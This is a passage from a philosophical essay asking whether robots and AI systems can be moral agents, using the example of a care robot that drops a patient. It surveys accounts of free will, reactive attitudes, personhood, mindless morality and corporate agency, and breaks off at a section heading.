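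The demonstration adds little, since nobody doubted that PERI would do what its program dictated. PERI is also a poor test case. Only the people watching consider dropping the globe bad. PERI does not know that it is bad, so it would fail Himma's condition of moral knowledge even if it had free will. The serious part of the argument is the dilemma that whatever a machine does results either from its program or from chance, and neither looks like free choice.

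Sullins replies that people are in the same position. Culture, education and brain chemistry shape what we believe and want, and he calls socialisation a kind of programming, so if programming disqualifies PERI, it disqualifies us too. He concludes that the robust free will Bringsjord demands is a "red herring".

Sullins's comparison between people and robots doesn't by itself show that moral agency is possible without robust free will. If both lack it, then either moral agency doesn't require it or nobody is a moral agent. To rule out the second possibility, Sullins needs the further premise that people are moral agents. Most of us accept that premise, but free-will sceptics such as Derk Pereboom think that people lack the control that deserved blame would require, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

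If we grant the premise, Sullins has shown that moral agency doesn't require robust free will. But it may still require a more modest kind, and humans may have that kind while PERI doesn't. Someone holding a globe can listen to a reason for putting it down gently and then do so, while PERI can do this only if its programmers thought of that reason beforehand. Sullins's own requirements for a moral agent still include something of this kind, though weaker than robust free will. No operator may directly control the robot, its behaviour must be complex enough that we have to explain it by intentions, and he asks for a "comparable level" of free will among the agents involved.

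Joseph Emile Nadeau, whom Sullins also discusses, thinks that machines have a better claim to free will than humans. He holds that an action is free only if the agent has fully reasoned it out, and that only something running on a strictly logical theorem prover could do that, so robots might become the first free agents on earth. Few people would accept this standard, but it shows that only some accounts of freedom imply that humans and machines are either both free or both unfree.

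### Design as manipulation

Sullins compares a robot's programmers to parents, who influence a child's moral decisions without being their only cause. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks designers are more like manipulators. On his account, a responsible agent controls its act, aims at it, and knows what harm will follow. His objection concerns control. He grants that a machine could meet the other two requirements, since its stored data could function as beliefs and desires, and it could learn from examples what harm looks like.

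Courtenage imagines that X wants Z to suffer and uses Y to bring it about. In one version, X secretly blocks everything Y might do that would spare Z. Y can still be responsible, because he may really want to do one of the things X has left open, such as emptying Z's bank account. In another version, X interferes with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y now does exactly what he wants, but X has chosen what Y wants, and Courtenage thinks this excuses Y. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of manipulation "covert nonconstraining control".

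Courtenage argues that a machine is always like Y, whose mind X has altered. People build machines to achieve human goals, and to be confident that a machine will do so, they have to determine what it seeks and how it chooses. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä had already argued in 2019 that robots' history of design prevents them from being responsible. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, cites this as one of the few arguments that come close to ruling out full moral status for robots in principle.

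This argument seems to excuse companies too, because people also design them. Founders set a company's aims and its rules for making decisions, yet most people think a chemical company can be responsible for poisoning a river. Courtenage replies that a company consists of human beings whose wills its founders did not design. Board members who care about the river can rewrite the company's policies. He thinks manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and in a company it is partial. The people who use and update a machine can also change it, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free.

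A free agent need not have free parts, since no neuron has free will. Courtenage's argument requires only that something in the agent not be determined by its design. A company's members meet this requirement, and what a machine has learned might too. A care robot that learned its job by watching thousands of nurses would pick up habits that no engineer chose or even knew about. Courtenage could answer that engineers decided that the robot should learn, and from whom. But parents also choose their children's schools, and we don't usually excuse the children for that reason once they have grown up.

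Courtenage considers some replies. Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are not deterministic. He answers that a person who rolls a die to decide what to do has chosen to rely on the die, whereas a machine's designers made that choice for it. Others might say that a machine can escape its design by rewriting its own code. He answers that it would have to judge the old code by standards that came from the design, and the same would be true of every later revision. This is correct, but a woman who reconsiders the values she grew up with also has to start from values she already has, so if the regress excuses the machine, it seems to excuse her too.

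Courtenage takes the possibility of a weaker design more seriously. Engineers might give a robot only a very general goal, to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from the happy people it meets. Courtenage accepts that a design might be weak enough to leave such a robot responsible, though he doesn't say how weak it would have to be. This is a large concession, because the objection is then that designers control too much, rather than that machines have designers at all, and the amount of control is a matter of degree and may change.

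The comparison with manipulation is also imperfect. Y presumably had aims of his own before X interfered, and part of what seems wrong is that X replaced them. A new robot has no earlier aims to replace. Alfred Mele's story of Ernie, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), suggests that this difference may not matter. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Nobody tampers with Ernie's mind, and he deliberates like anyone else, but many readers feel that he isn't responsible. Some compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both exist, answer that he is. They argue that he differs from other people in a deterministic world only in that somebody planned the causes of his act, and they don't see why that should matter if he can reason and control himself as well as we can.

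Anyone who excuses Ernie because of the goddess would, oddly, have to treat two identical care robots differently if engineers designed one and the other came together through a very unlikely factory accident. Only the designed robot would have an excuse for dropping the old man, although both heard the same request and weighed it in the same way. The goddess also planned what Ernie did, while nobody at the manufacturer planned for the robot to drop a patient. If designers do intend the harm, as they might with a weapon, it is natural to look past the machine and blame them. They look much less like manipulators if the harm came from habits of the machine that they neither chose nor foresaw.

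Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a more qualified conclusion than Courtenage. An artificial system can respond to moral reasons, but it normally does so by deferring to someone else's moral judgement, so it lacks the autonomy that responsibility requires. Some special kinds of design might avoid the problem, but Gudmunsen thinks the best prospect is to let artificial organisms evolve into moral agents. Nobody would have written their values down in advance, but engineers who decide which organisms survive may still select for the values they want, much as dog breeders select for traits.

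### Free will as good explanation

Courtenage rejects functional accounts of responsibility because they rely on what observers can see, and observers can't see covert manipulation. The most developed functional account of free will in machines comes from List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He thinks that we should not look for a mysterious inner property or for indeterminism in the code. An agent has free will if it meets three conditions:

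- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** at least sometimes, there are different things it could do.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with two conditional statements. When a committee member raises her arm to vote "yes", her intention is the difference-making cause if she would not have raised her arm without it, and if she would also have raised it in other, similar circumstances in which she had the intention. The exact state of her neurons is a poor cause in this sense because it is too specific. If a few of them had fired differently, she would still have voted "yes".

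Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a deterministic machine. To solve this, List distinguishes levels of description. Suppose the care robot's processor could be in any of four exact states, and that in all four the robot has the same beliefs and goals. It has registered "stop" and is deciding whether to put the man down. From two of these states the code leads to putting him down, and from the other two it leads to lifting him further. The exact state determines which of these happens, but the robot's beliefs and goals alone leave both possible. List thinks that free will requires alternatives at the level of beliefs and goals, and that determinism in the circuits doesn't remove them.

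Almost anything has alternatives if we describe it vaguely enough. A tossed coin could land either way if the description leaves out its spin. List therefore also requires that treating the thing as an agent that chooses explains it better than not doing so. That rules out the coin, and he thinks it also rules out thermostats and chess computers, since a rule that takes each board position to the next explains a chess computer equally well. By this test, Bringsjord was right that his robot PERI lacks free will, but the reason is that its short program explains everything it does. A more complex system with an equally deterministic program might pass.

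Incompatibilists will say that List has changed the subject, because they require that the agent be able to do otherwise with every physical fact held fixed. He replies that no judge asks for this. Judges distinguish a premeditated crime from something a man did while sleepwalking, and List's three conditions explain the distinction. He also notes that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey were compatibilists. Some compatibilists go further than List and say that free will doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Daniel Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" and whose stand we still regard as free. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up his values.

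The role of complexity in List's account is more troubling. He says a system counts as a choosing agent, much as people do, if it is too complex to explain in practice without referring to intentions. But what we can explain in practice depends on our tools. If engineers could explain every output of a language model in simple mechanical terms, the model would seem to lose its free will without changing. List can answer this because he allows that good explanation might be only evidence of real capacities, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But then the difficulty of explaining a system mechanically is weak evidence, because the weather, which makes no choices, is also difficult to explain that way.

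In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some AI systems already meet List's conditions. He considers agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and a means of carrying out their plans. One example is Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft by setting itself tasks, writing code to carry them out and correcting the code when the game reports an error. The other is Spitenik, a hypothetical assassin drone. According to Martela, we can explain what these agents do only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this "functional" free will and says that it implies neither consciousness nor a power to alter physical chains of cause and effect. The headline of Aalto University's announcement of the study, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, omits the word "functional".

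Spitenik is hypothetical, so it can only illustrate what would follow if someone built such a drone. Voyager is real, and it does seem more useful to say that it is looking for iron than to list its operations. But "only" is too strong, since an engineer could describe Voyager as a loop that proposes a task, generates code, runs it and stores whatever works. List is more cautious about existing systems. In a later version of his paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), he writes that he mainly wants to set out the criteria, not settle whether any current system meets them. He also says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because a responsible agent must also be able to think morally. So even if Martela is right that Voyager has free will, it might, like a fox, not be to blame for anything it does.

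Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, proposed a more direct test. Porter turned off the randomness in a language model's output, so that the same prompt would always produce the same answer, and then gave the model moral dilemmas. Porter then added personal relationships and social pressure to the dilemmas, and planned to count changed judgements as signs of responsiveness to reasons. But social pressure is often a bad reason to change one's mind, so a model would do well on this test by giving in to it and would look unresponsive if it kept to a correct verdict.

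*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, accepts his conditions for free will as necessary but not sufficient. The paper argues that they describe "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly. It holds that free will strong enough for responsibility also requires an agent to be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which requires feeling. It also warns that developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision.

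The warning is reasonable, but List never says that a free system is responsible, let alone that its freedom excuses the people who built it. Blaming the system would not rule out blaming them, since two people can both be to blame for one injury. The critique is also wrong that List treats higher-level states as summaries with no causal power, because his third condition requires them to make a difference to what the agent does. Its point about goals is better. A care robot that could never ask whether keeping to the ward's schedule was worth a patient's distress would lack something we expect of a responsible nurse, however cleverly it kept to the schedule.

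### Strawson's reversal

Everyone discussed so far has agreed that we must find out whether an agent is free before we decide whether to blame it. P. F. Strawson thought this was the wrong place to start. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) he described a dispute between "optimists", who think responsibility survives determinism because blame and punishment remain useful, and "pessimists", who think blame is just only if people have a freedom that determinism would destroy. Strawson thought both sides had neglected how people actually respond to one another's good and ill will. The optimists had left this out, and the pessimists had tried to replace it with obscure metaphysics. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person.

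Strawson then looked at what makes us give up resentment. When we learn that a person didn't know what he was doing or that somebody pushed him, we stop resenting the act but still regard him as someone we could resent on another occasion. When we learn that he is a small child or severely mentally ill, we take what Strawson called the "objective attitude" and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. In neither case do we give up resentment on the grounds that the act had causes. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it can't be a reason to treat everyone as a special case.

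Strawson added that people couldn't permanently give up these attitudes, even if they accepted a theory that they should, because ordinary human relationships consist largely of them. If people could choose, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose. This is a powerful defence of blaming people, but it doesn't help the daughter much, because human life doesn't depend on resenting care robots. Hospitals can easily take the objective attitude towards the robots, and already do when they send one back for repair.

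Strawson's claim is about what responsibility depends on, whereas Clark's is that a wish to punish leads people to believe in free will. Clark's claim could be true even if Strawson's is false.

On a strong reading of Strawson, being responsible is nothing more than being held responsible. The daughter then has no further fact to discover, and free will is at most a name for what we attribute to people we already blame. The problem with this reading is that a community could never blame the wrong person. For example, if a village blamed an old woman for a hailstorm, she would be responsible for it.

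Müller argues against a parallel view about moral status, on which how we decide to respond to robots determines their status. He likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care. If that kind of concern were enough, pencils would have moral status, and the objection still holds if a whole society shares the concern. On such a view, nobody could be right or wrong about who matters, and there could be no moral progress. His argument is about being owed something rather than being to blame, but it works equally well against the strong reading of Strawson. Strawson probably didn't hold that view anyway, since he carefully examined the facts that make resentment inappropriate.

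### Being a fair target

R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), offers a reading that allows people to be mistaken about who is responsible. Holding someone responsible means holding them to moral demands and being ready to resent them if they fail, and a person *is* responsible when it would be fair to treat them this way. On this reading, the villagers are wrong about the old woman, because it isn't fair to blame her for something she didn't do.

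But whether blame is fair depends on what its target is like. Wallace thinks it is fair to hold people to moral demands only if they can grasp and apply moral reasons and can control what they do in the light of those reasons. This is close to what other philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. So although Wallace begins with the practice of blame, he ends with a list of properties that an agent must have before anyone may fairly blame it. He keeps the reversal only in his explanation of why these properties matter. They matter because blaming someone who lacked them would be unfair, not because metaphysics has shown that they amount to free will.

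Wallace thinks that determinism doesn't threaten people's freedom in this sense, because people can have a general power without using it on a particular occasion. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. Incompatibilists can accept his definition of responsibility and reply that fairness requires more. If events before a man's birth guaranteed that he would not use his power to resist, they think it is unfair to blame him for not using it. The dispute about free will then becomes a dispute about what is fair. Similarly, a well-made robot might have both of Wallace's powers, but Courtenage would still say that it is unfair to blame it for acting on aims that other people gave it.

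In *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2017), David Shoemaker tries to give our responses a larger role without returning to the strong reading. He compares being blameworthy with being funny. Puns, pratfalls and deadpan remarks have little in common except that they merit amusement, and we can't say what merits amusement without referring to a human sense of humour. Similarly, he argues, people are blameworthy, in the sense of being accountable to others, because they merit anger. These responses can still be mistaken. A drunk man can laugh at something that isn't funny, and a hungry man can be angry with someone who doesn't merit it.

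Shoemaker asks whether anger fits its target, while Wallace asks whether blame is fair. The answers can differ, just as a joke can be funny even if it would be cruel to laugh. But the obvious reason a sneer merits anger and a muscle spasm doesn't is that the sneer shows how little the person cares about us. That is a fact about the person, so Shoemaker's account also relies on properties of the person. Shoemaker can accept this and say that all these properties have in common is our tendency to be angry at them. If so, it will be hard to say whether a robot that ignores a request merits anger, because our sense of what merits anger developed among human beings and we have had little practice in correcting each other's anger at machines.

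### Must a target of blame be able to feel it?

Strawson's emphasis on emotion has led some philosophers to conclude that only a being with feelings can be a proper target. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To blame someone is to direct an emotion such as resentment or anger at them.
2. This emotion has an aim, which is to make the offender realise what they have done to you.
3. Something without feelings cannot realise this in the right way.
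4. So something without feelings is not a proper target of blame.

Courtenage attributes an argument of this kind to Baddorf, who used it to deny that companies are morally responsible. Stephanie Collins sets a similar requirement, a felt awareness that one will do wrong, but thinks a company can meet it through its members. Courtenage replies that we do hold companies to account while knowing that they feel nothing, as when we boycott a firm that dumps sewage in a river. He suggests that blame doesn't have to be symmetrical. An angry customer can turn her anger into lost sales, which the company can register.

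This shows that people try to influence companies, but not necessarily that they blame them. A boycott can be a way of managing a company, and managing belongs to Strawson's objective attitude. We would have better evidence of blame if customers resented the company itself, not just its directors, and if an apology from it changed how they felt. Collins could still say that the apology counts only because the people behind it are sorry.

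The third step is weaker than it looks. Realising what you have done to someone is largely a matter of understanding that he asked you to stop, that he is in pain because of you, and that he has a legitimate complaint. Semler and Véliz disagreed about whether a being that had never felt anything could understand all this, and the argument about targets assumes Véliz's answer. Anger may also have other aims, such as getting the offender to make amends or behave differently next time.

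Wallace's account doesn't support the conclusion either. We worry about unfair blame mainly because it can hurt people who don't deserve it. Blame can't hurt a robot that feels nothing, so it can't be unfair to the robot in that way, though it might be pointless, which is a different objection. On its own, this reasoning would also make hammers fair targets of blame, so something besides fairness must explain why we don't blame them.

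Gary Watson's essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) treats the reactive attitudes as the beginnings of communication. To resent someone is to begin to address a moral demand to them, which makes no sense if they couldn't understand it. This explains why we don't blame hammers and why we blame small children only a little. It would also rule out blaming PERI, which couldn't understand a complaint about the globe. It would not rule out blaming a care robot that could understand the daughter's complaint, judge whether it was justified and change what it did, even if the robot felt nothing while she was shouting at it.

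## Must a moral agent be a person?

Even if the care robot could understand the daughter's complaint and act on it, her friend could still say that it isn't a person and that only persons can be to blame. Whether this adds anything depends on what the friend means by "person." "Only adults may vote" is a useful rule because an official can check someone's age. "Only eligible voters may vote" is also true, but it doesn't help the official decide who is eligible. If being a person is like being an adult, the friend has named something that moral agency depends on. But if "person" just means "moral agent," the friend has only repeated that the robot isn't one.

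### Locke, Frankfurt and Dennett

John Locke used "person" in both ways. In the chapter on identity that he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he first describes a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. We could in principle find out whether the robot fits this description before we decide whether to blame it. But later in the chapter Locke calls "person" a "forensic" term, one that belongs to courts and judgement. We use it to assign actions and their merit, and it applies only to intelligent agents capable of a law and of happiness and misery. If we call the robot a person in this sense, we are already saying that its acts can count for or against it.

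Locke connects the two senses through memory. He thinks a past act is someone's own if she is conscious of having done it. He considers a man who does wrong while drunk and remembers nothing when sober. Courts punish him because they can't tell real forgetting from pretence, but Locke thinks that on Judgement Day nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of. So a court can be wrong about who is responsible, and Locke's account isn't simply circular. But memory only determines which acts belong to someone. A robot could store a perfect record of every lift and have no idea that dropping people is wrong. Locke excludes such a robot by requiring that a person be capable of a law, but whether the robot has that capacity is most of what we were asking when we asked if it was a moral agent.

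In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt tried to describe persons without mentioning law or merit. Animals want things, but people also have wants about their wants. A smoker may wish she didn't crave cigarettes, and she may want her desire to stay healthy to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls this last kind of want a second-order volition and thinks that nobody is a person without some. He compares two addicts who both want the drug and also want to abstain. One of them wants to act on his desire to abstain and feels defeated whenever he gives in. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a class that also includes animals and small children, and says that he is not a person.

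This lets us check whether the care robot can examine its own priorities and try to change which of them guides it, or whether the schedule simply overrides the patient's request because it has the larger weight. It is harder to say why second-order volitions matter so much. Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that they are only more desires, and that someone could be as indifferent to a conflict among them as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt needs some reason to think that the higher desire represents the addict and the craving doesn't. If the reason is that the higher desire is the person's own, Frankfurt has used the idea of a person to explain what makes someone a person. He answered that people can commit themselves to a desire decisively enough to end the series of higher-order desires, though it isn't clear why a commitment should have an authority that a desire lacks.

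Even if Frankfurt escapes this circle, his account of personhood doesn't add a new requirement for moral agency. He defined persons by their second-order volitions because only a being that has them can find that its will isn't the one it wants, so free will can be a problem only for such a being. Anyone who says that a moral agent must be a person in Frankfurt's sense is therefore requiring a kind of self-control, which belongs to the dispute about free will.

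Daniel Dennett made the circle explicit. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) he lists six conditions that a person must meet:

1. It is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can take that stance towards them in return.
5. It can use language.
6. It is self-conscious, in a way that lets it reflect on its own desires, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

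The third condition depends on other people. Dennett thinks that treating something as a person is partly what makes it one, so we don't first establish that it is a person and then treat it as one. By blaming the robot, the daughter would help it meet this condition, and the friend could not reasonably tell her to wait until somebody had shown that it was a person.

If whether a being is a person depends partly on the stance people take towards it, how serious the circularity is depends on the stance. Dennett's first three conditions describe what he calls an intentional system, something whose behaviour we can predict by assuming that it is rational and has beliefs and desires. Taking that stance helps people predict what a chess computer will do but teaches them nothing about a stone, so whether it works still depends on the thing itself. The circularity is more serious if the stance is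 a moral one, in which we hold something to its obligations. If a being can't be a person until people hold it responsible, they can't justify holding it responsible by saying that it is a person.

Dennett also doubts that the six conditions are enough. He treats the moral notion of a person as an ideal that nobody fully meets, so any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary. He adds that evidence that someone knowingly and freely did wrong is itself a reason to doubt that he is a person. If so, personhood would be a strange requirement for blame, because we would have most reason to doubt it when someone had knowingly and freely done wrong.

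Dennett later discussed HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Sullins, Dennett held that HAL could be a murderer if it had a guilty state of mind and "higher order intentionality", meaning beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. Personhood isn't part of this test, so a jury that knew whether HAL met these conditions would learn nothing more by asking whether it was also a person.

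### A robot nurse

Sullins wants to drop personhood as a requirement altogether. He proposes three questions to ask about a robot instead:

1. Is it significantly autonomous, in the engineer's sense that nobody else is directly controlling it?
2. Is its behaviour so complex that we have to explain it by an intention or predisposition to do good or harm?
3. Is it in a position of responsibility, so that we can make sense of what it does only by supposing that it believes it has a duty to someone?

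If the answer to all three is yes, the robot is a moral agent. Its intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent, and it need not be conscious.

Sullins's main example is a robot that does a nurse's job, so we can apply his questions to the robot that dropped the man. If a technician was steering it through a camera, it was what Sullins calls a telerobot, and any blame belongs to people. If it ran on its own program, it passes the first test, as do bacteria and a robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route. If it dropped the man because a motor failed, we can explain the fall without mentioning its intentions. If it registered "stop", compared the request with its schedule and carried on, we would naturally say that it ignored him. It might pass the third test if, after the fall, it stayed with him, called for help and handled the next patient more carefully, and if the only sensible explanation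 was that it believed it owed its patients care. Sullins says that nobody had built such a machine when he wrote. He compares simpler robots with trained animals. A guide dog shares some of the praise that we give its trainer, while a guard dog's owner takes most of the blame for what the dog does.

What we "have to" suppose about the robot depends on how we describe it. A programmer might explain its behaviour after the fall with a rule that sounds the alarm whenever a sensor detects someone on the floor. Sullins asks us to judge from a reasonable level of description, but he doesn't say why the programmer's level is less reasonable than the daughter's. We would learn more from a long and varied record than from a single incident, because a short rule can produce one caring act much more easily than a thousand different ones.

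Sullins also ties moral agency more closely to personhood than he suggests. He implies that a robot with all three features would have rights and responsibilities equivalent to those of a capable human adult, and that we would have to treat it as a moral equal. That is the moral standing of a person, so his robot nurse would be a person. He does deny that it must first have a soul, a mind or consciousness. On his view, the robot's moral agency would give it the standing of a person, which reverses the friend's order. This view needs a further premise, because having duties doesn't obviously entitle a machine to equal rights. For example, a robot that can't suffer would gain nothing from a right not to be tortured.

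### Mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate morality from responsibility. They want a concept of a moral agent that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call the result "mind-less morality". Sullins builds on their work.

Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. If we describe a human nurse only as contracting muscles, we won't find an agent. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Someone watching a care robot on a ward sees it slow down when a patient gasps, start its rounds unprompted and, after slipping on a wet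 floor, begin to take wet floors slowly. At that level, the robot is an agent. An engineer who looks at its learning program sees one fixed set of rules running on new data, so at her level the robot isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders can accept both descriptions because they define agency only relative to a level.

They judge whether an agent is morally good by setting a threshold on the observed features. For example, the feature might be *v*, the speed at which a patient moves downwards, with a limit of 0.5 metres per second.

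- The robot is good if *v* ≤ 0.5 in every lift.
- It is evil if *v* > 0.5 in at least one lift.

A robot that lowers 9,999 patients gently and drops one therefore counts as evil, and so does a human nurse with the same record, even if somebody pushed her. We could add further features to represent excuses, such as being pushed. But to decide which excuses to include, we would have to answer the questions about knowledge and control that Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid.

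The method is useful because a hospital could compare machines, animals and whole departments by the same standard, and withdraw any that repeatedly crossed the threshold, without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Floridi and Sanders count animals, organisations and artificial agents as possible moral agents by the same criteria.

### Causes of harm and wrongdoers

The usual objection is that this describes sources of harm, not agents who can answer for it. On Himma's definition, a moral agent that isn't accountable is close to a contradiction. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) discusses Bruno Latour's example of a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump, all of which can make drivers slow down. Latour used it to argue that we should look for morality in things as well as in people. Brey agrees that the speed bump matters morally, but says that it has no intentions,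 unlike the people who put it there. He calls anything that helps to produce a moral outcome a "moral factor". The speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving, while a pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental one.

Brey's best reason for distinguishing agents from factors is that we deal with them differently. We can change what a speed bump does only by rebuilding or removing it, whereas we can argue with a person first, and we usually prefer to. This contrast was sharper in 2014 than it is now, because anyone can argue with a chatbot and often get it to change its answer. But the contrast is still a good reason to ask whether explaining to the care robot why the old man's request mattered would change how it treats the next patient, or whether engineers would have to retrain it.

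Brey assumes that some machines will be able to deliberate about right and wrong. He would call them "quasi-moral agents" because he thinks they would still lack free will and the ability to feel praise and blame. That conclusion depends on moral agency requiring both, and both requirements are disputed. His objection to Floridi and Sanders doesn't depend on either. Their definition of moral agency leaves out responsibility, so the daughter can't use it to decide whether the robot wronged her father or merely injured him, whatever responsibility turns out to require.

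The choice of level can also leave people out of view. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between human moral agents and computers, and asks whether a program could rewrite itself so thoroughly that its designer would no longer be responsible. An observer who stays at the bedside level cannot see the designer, and so will never find a reason to blame her.

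### Companies

A company is a better test case, because people seriously hold companies responsible, yet hardly anyone thinks a company has the moral standing of a human adult. It can own property and sign contracts, but dissolving it doesn't kill anyone. If companies really can be to blame, some moral agents are not persons in the sense of having that standing.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies can be responsible for what they do. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) sets out their account and extends it to machines. On this account, an agent must be able to represent how things are and how it wants them to be, and to act to close the gap. It is fit to be responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which are better, and controls which one it takes. A chemical company, for example, has reports on the river,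 targets for the year and staff to carry out its decisions. It can also commission a study of how its waste affects the fish and act on the findings.

Someone might reply that this is only a roundabout way of talking about the staff. List and Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting. Suppose the hospital's three directors agree to withdraw the care robots if and only if the robots are dangerous and the wards can manage without them.

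| | Are the robots dangerous? | Can the wards manage? | Withdraw the robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board could instead vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, but then it would withdraw the robots although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to every question if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, gives them equal weight and treats all questions alike. They conclude that, to stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject, so we can't simply infer its judgements from theirs.

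Pettit thinks something similar happens with blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company, but the manslaughter trial collapsed and no court convicted anyone. If we blame only individuals in such cases, and each of them did only a little wrong, Pettit thinks we will leave some of the responsibility unassigned. A sceptic could answer that many small acts of carelessness may add up to a disaster, and that the total blame need not match the number of deaths.

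Others, including Collins, accept that companies are responsible but point out that a company has conscious members. This seems a fair reply about consciousness. When the chemical company judges that it is poisoning the river, some member has read the report and knows what poison does. So companies can't show that moral agency could exist where nobody feels anything. But if List and Pettit are right, companies show that a responsible agent need not itself have the standing of a person, even if it must have persons as members.

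List and Pettit do call such groups persons, but they mean only that a company can take on obligations and answer for them, and they don't give it equal standing with human beings. Laukyte also derives personhood from what an agent can do. The starting points are rational action and interaction with other agents, and responsibility and personhood are supposed to follow from these. Laukyte concludes that artificial agents that meet the conditions should have rights similar to those of companies. (List and Pettit seem to reject the comparison, but Laukyte notes that they had only a very simple robot in mind.)

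Laukyte moves too quickly from harm to responsibility. The argument is that agents that affect one another can do harm, and that where there is harm we can ask who is responsible for it. But we can ask the same question when a falling roof tile hurts someone, and the tile is not to blame. The requirement that companies meet and roof tiles don't is the ability to judge that one option is worse than another. A company meets it by employing people who can make that judgment, whereas a robot would have to make it itself.

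### Standing that people confer

In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) thinks philosophers should stop looking for the property that gives an entity moral status. He sets out their usual reasoning as a syllogism: an entity has some property, anything with that property has a certain moral status, and so the entity has that status. He doubts both premises, because we can't directly observe whether a robot is conscious and there is no "Book of Values" that lists which properties matter. Anyone who relies on the syllogism also can only conclude that elderly people are confused when they stroke the robot Paro and talk to it like a pet or a baby, even though they know it is a machine.

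Coeckelbergh proposes that moral standing arises from relations. How a robot appears to the people who live with it depends on their language, habits and culture, and no way of seeing it is automatically correct. David Gunkel, who wrote *The Machine Question* (2012), takes a similar view. He draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that we feel the ethical demand of another being when we face it, before we investigate what it is.

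Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also discuss agents, but their relational accounts are mainly about moral patients, because they want to know how we should treat robots. The approach is harder to apply to blame. One family on the ward may regard the robot as a trusted colleague while the next regards it as a hoist. If the robot drops a patient in each family's room, doing the same thing for the same reasons, it can't be to blame in only one of them. Coeckelbergh allows that some ways of seeing a robot are better than others, but something has to make them better, and what the robot can understand is an obvious candidate.

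Another problem is that Coeckelbergh's doubts about the premises also apply to other people, whose minds we can't observe directly. He accepts Torrance's remark that his own starting problem belongs to the Cartesian tradition he wants to leave behind. He answers that we don't need absolute certainty, because we already have practical knowledge of others from dealing with them. But if we don't need certainty, our uncertainty about a robot's properties is no reason to stop asking about them.

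In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community confers on something to solve a problem. The bundle includes responsibilities, which the thing owes others, and rights, which others must respect. They think a community can confer some of these obligations without the rest. Under maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hides behind a chain of companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor to whom they owe care. Neither arrangement required anyone to believe that the ship or the river was conscious.

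The river is a patient in this scheme. The ship looks like an agent, but it didn't act for a reason, and a court that sells it is making sure somebody gets paid, not blaming the ship. The distinction between blame and liability makes a practical difference, which is the test Leibo and colleagues take from William James, though they might disagree that it passes. A captain who understands why it was wrong to ram the pier may steer differently tomorrow, but a ship can't understand the explanation. A community can decide to make something liable, but that decision doesn't give it the ability to understand.

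American slavery is an uglier example of separating the rights and responsibilities bundled together in personhood. In *Federalist* No. 54 (1788), James Madison has an imagined Southerner argue that the law treats a slave as property when a master sells him, but as "a moral person" when it punishes him for violence. Enslaved people had the responsibilities of persons and almost none of the rights. If personhood were only what a community found it useful to confer, it would be hard to say what the law had got wrong. Leibo and colleagues could answer that a different bundle would have been more useful, but usefulness depends on whose interests count, and the slaveholders had already decided that.

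### Could a whole society be wrong?

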